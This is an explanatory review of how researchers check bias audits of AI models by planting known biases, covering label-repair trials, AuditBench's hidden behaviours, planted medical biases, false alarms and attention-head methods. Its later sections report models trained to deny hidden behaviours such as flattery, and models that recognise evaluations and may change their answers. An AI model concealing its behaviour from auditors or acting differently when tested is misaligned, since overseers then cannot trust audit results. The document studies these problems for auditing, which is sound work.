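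In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) combined equivalence tests with planted bias. They asked five recent models to judge applications for jobs, loans and urgent medical care that were identical except for the applicant's name. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran didn't find this reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

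To check that they could have found a bias, they planted disparities of four sizes in the medical rankings.

| Planted disparity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates followed the planted sizes, but the two smallest could have been due to chance. This matters because the largest ranking penalty in the earlier study was only 0.067 positions. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore collected more hiring data, which showed that any penalty for Black applicants was below 0.052 positions. For loans and medical care, the smallest penalties they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so they couldn't rule out a penalty of the published size.

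### Trials with biased labels

Researchers can also plant bias to test whether a method for repairing labels works. In *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023), Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues tested six such methods on standard datasets whose labels they assumed to be correct. In some trials, they changed the labels of randomly chosen members of one group to positive. In others, they also changed labels in the other group to negative. They then trained models on the original, corrupted and repaired labels.

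The method that restored the most original labels produced models hardly fairer than those trained on the corrupted labels. A method that clustered similar cases reduced discrimination the most, but also reduced accuracy. A hybrid of several techniques best balanced fairness and accuracy. The number of labels a method repairs is therefore a poor guide to how much bias it removes, since the remaining errors may still favour one group.

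The trial also tested the shortcut of repairing the test labels with the same method as the training labels. Three of the six methods then made models look more accurate than they were and, when the planted bias was large, slightly less discriminatory. An auditor would have needed the original labels to notice this.

Random changes to labels are simpler than human prejudice. In 2021, *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* used a more complicated bias. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate people's judgments of whether online comments were toxic, and stopped the training early. These networks exaggerated the link between toxicity and certain identity groups. The researchers then replaced the human labels on 95% of the training comments with the networks' labels.

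Training on everything and then fine-tuning on the human labels gave the most accurate models. These models also did best on two fairness measures that improve with accuracy. A third measure was how often a model rated a harmless comment about an identity group as more toxic than a harmless comment that didn't mention the group. An unbiased model would do so half the time. Models trained only on the human labels came closest, but their rate still exceeded 50% by 17.7 percentage points, compared with 18.2 for one of the alternatives.

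The results depended heavily on the planted labels. When the researchers raised the accuracy of the networks' labels from 95% to 95.5%, the benefit of fine-tuning fell from 0.6 points to 0.1. The human labels may also have been biased, so the trial measured only the extra bias that the networks added.

### Finding a bias without knowing what to look for

In those trials, the researchers knew which bias they were measuring. In a harder trial, researchers hide a behaviour in a model and an auditor tries to identify it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and deferring to users, and trained them not to admit to these when asked. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

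The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary chat alone. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had a second model write many opening passages for the target model to continue. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the same tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. A high detection rate for one kind of planted model may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for others.

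In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted demographic biases in medical models. One bias led models to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis more often in women, another to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third to choose low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor investigated 163 of these models, starting from ten answers that showed the bias. It did best on the race bias and worst on the age bias. When the auditor had no access to the models' internals, it did much better on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning than on models that didn't.

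Planting a bias can also damage a model. Some methods made the models worse at medicine or gave their reasoning an unusual style. Models with the race bias revealed more about it when they had kept more of their medical accuracy, while models with the gender bias revealed less when they had kept more of their chat ability. A test's success on damaged models may therefore be a poor guide to its success on normal ones. Wang and colleagues reduced the damage by blending each trained model with its original version.

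### False alarms

A test that reports bias in everything would pass any trial with only biased models, so a trial also needs cases where nothing relevant has changed. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 3,822 short texts, each about two people and a stereotype, such as lacking stamina. AI judges decided whether each text pointed to one person, which counted as bias, or to neither. They then added typing errors to about a quarter of the words and asked the judges again.

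| AI judge | Changed from neutral to biased | Changed from biased to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

For the weakest judge, typing errors turned about 11% of neutral verdicts into findings of bias and almost never did the reverse. The difference for GPT-5.4 could be due to chance. If one group of writers makes more typing errors than another, a weak judge could wrongly report more bias in that group's writing. Ryu and colleagues didn't check whether the new verdicts matched the stereotypes, or whether people still understood the altered texts the same way.

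Mistakes in a test's design can cause false alarms too. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 standard deviations lower than white applicants. The gap appeared because their flawed method of assigning names had put Black names on weaker applications. Comparing scores for the same applications reduced the estimated effect of the rewording to 0.01 standard deviations.

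Tests that look inside a model have similar problems. Some methods try to trace bias to individual attention heads, the components that move information between words, and then switch those heads off. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) examined a method that scores each head by its activity during biased and fair answers. On one model, these scores had a correlation of −0.95 with scores based only on answer length, so the method seemed to be detecting length.

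Alam then asked the model for very short answers. Length now explained only 1% of the variation in the scores, which ruled it out as the explanation. But the experiment didn't show that the heads represented bias either. In 59 of 60 short answers, the "biased" label coincided with the mention of a social group, partly because of how the labels worked, so the data couldn't show which of the two the scores measured. This result applies to one way of collecting answers, and a different experiment might still trace a bias to particular heads.

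Switching off the selected heads didn't make either model Alam tested fairer. One attempt appeared to reduce bias by 12.7 percentage points, but 31% of the answers had become impossible to classify. Alam also switched off the heads that scored highly for fair answers. This changed 21 answers from fair to biased and none from biased to fair, which shows that the experiment could detect an effect.

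### When a model recognises the test

Planted bias can't guarantee that a model will behave normally during a test, because the model may detect that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran's study gave models four copies of one application with different names. When the researchers asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models also gave all four applicants the same rank every time.

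Those ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference, because the models also tied applicants who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and the instructions allowed ties between equal candidates. But the ties can't show how the models would treat applicants who weren't otherwise identical. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore hid the names among applications of varying quality, and the models then described only 2% of requests as fairness tests.

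Even the test for recognition had false alarms. When "a test of fairness" was one of several possible answers, the models chose it for 70% of the disguised requests, but also for 74% of similar requests that contained no contrast between groups.

Passing a test for bias is weaker evidence of fairness if a biased model can recognise the test. Suppose a fair model passes an obvious test 95% of the time and a biased one passes 20% of the time. An auditor who at first thought the two equally likely should be 83% confident that a model that passes is fair. Now suppose the biased model recognises the test 90% of the time and then behaves like the fair one. It would pass 87.5% of the time, so the auditor should be only 52% confident that a model that passes is fair.

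The problem seems to be growing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI also notes that a model's reasoning about how others will grade or monitor it may not stay visible in what it writes. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote that much cleaner results from future models could make it more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

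These warnings concern misbehaviour in general, not bias towards particular groups, and a model that recognises a test may still behave as usual. But obvious bias tests are among the easiest to recognise, and developers have had years to train models on them. In Guey and colleagues' study, two well-known tests found almost no bias because most models nearly always answered "unknown" or "equal". When other tests required a choice between equally qualified candidates, the models often favoured women, but their free writing still followed male stereotypes.

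If the model detects that it is taking a bias test and the raters don't, it may look less biased than they are only because it changes its answers for the test. Disguising the test from both makes the comparison fairer. To check the disguised test, an auditor could plant a bias in the model that appears only when a test isn't obvious, then see whether the disguised test finds it.

### What planted biases leave open

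Natural biases may be harder to find than planted ones. Researchers usually plant a simple rule, such as recommending a lower dose for Asian patients, and strengthen it until the model follows it reliably. A real rater might penalise a foreign name only on a mediocre essay about politics. A test that finds 80% of planted biases could therefore find far fewer natural ones. Researchers could make the trial more realistic by using several methods to plant weaker and more complicated biases, but they still wouldn't know how closely it resembled real prejudice.

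The people who design the trial may also share the raters' bias. They choose which biases to plant and whose scores to trust. Suppose the designers, the expert panel and the raters all mistake length for quality. The "clean" scores then contain a length bias, and so does the model trained on them. If a test detected that bias, the designers would wrongly count the result as a false alarm.
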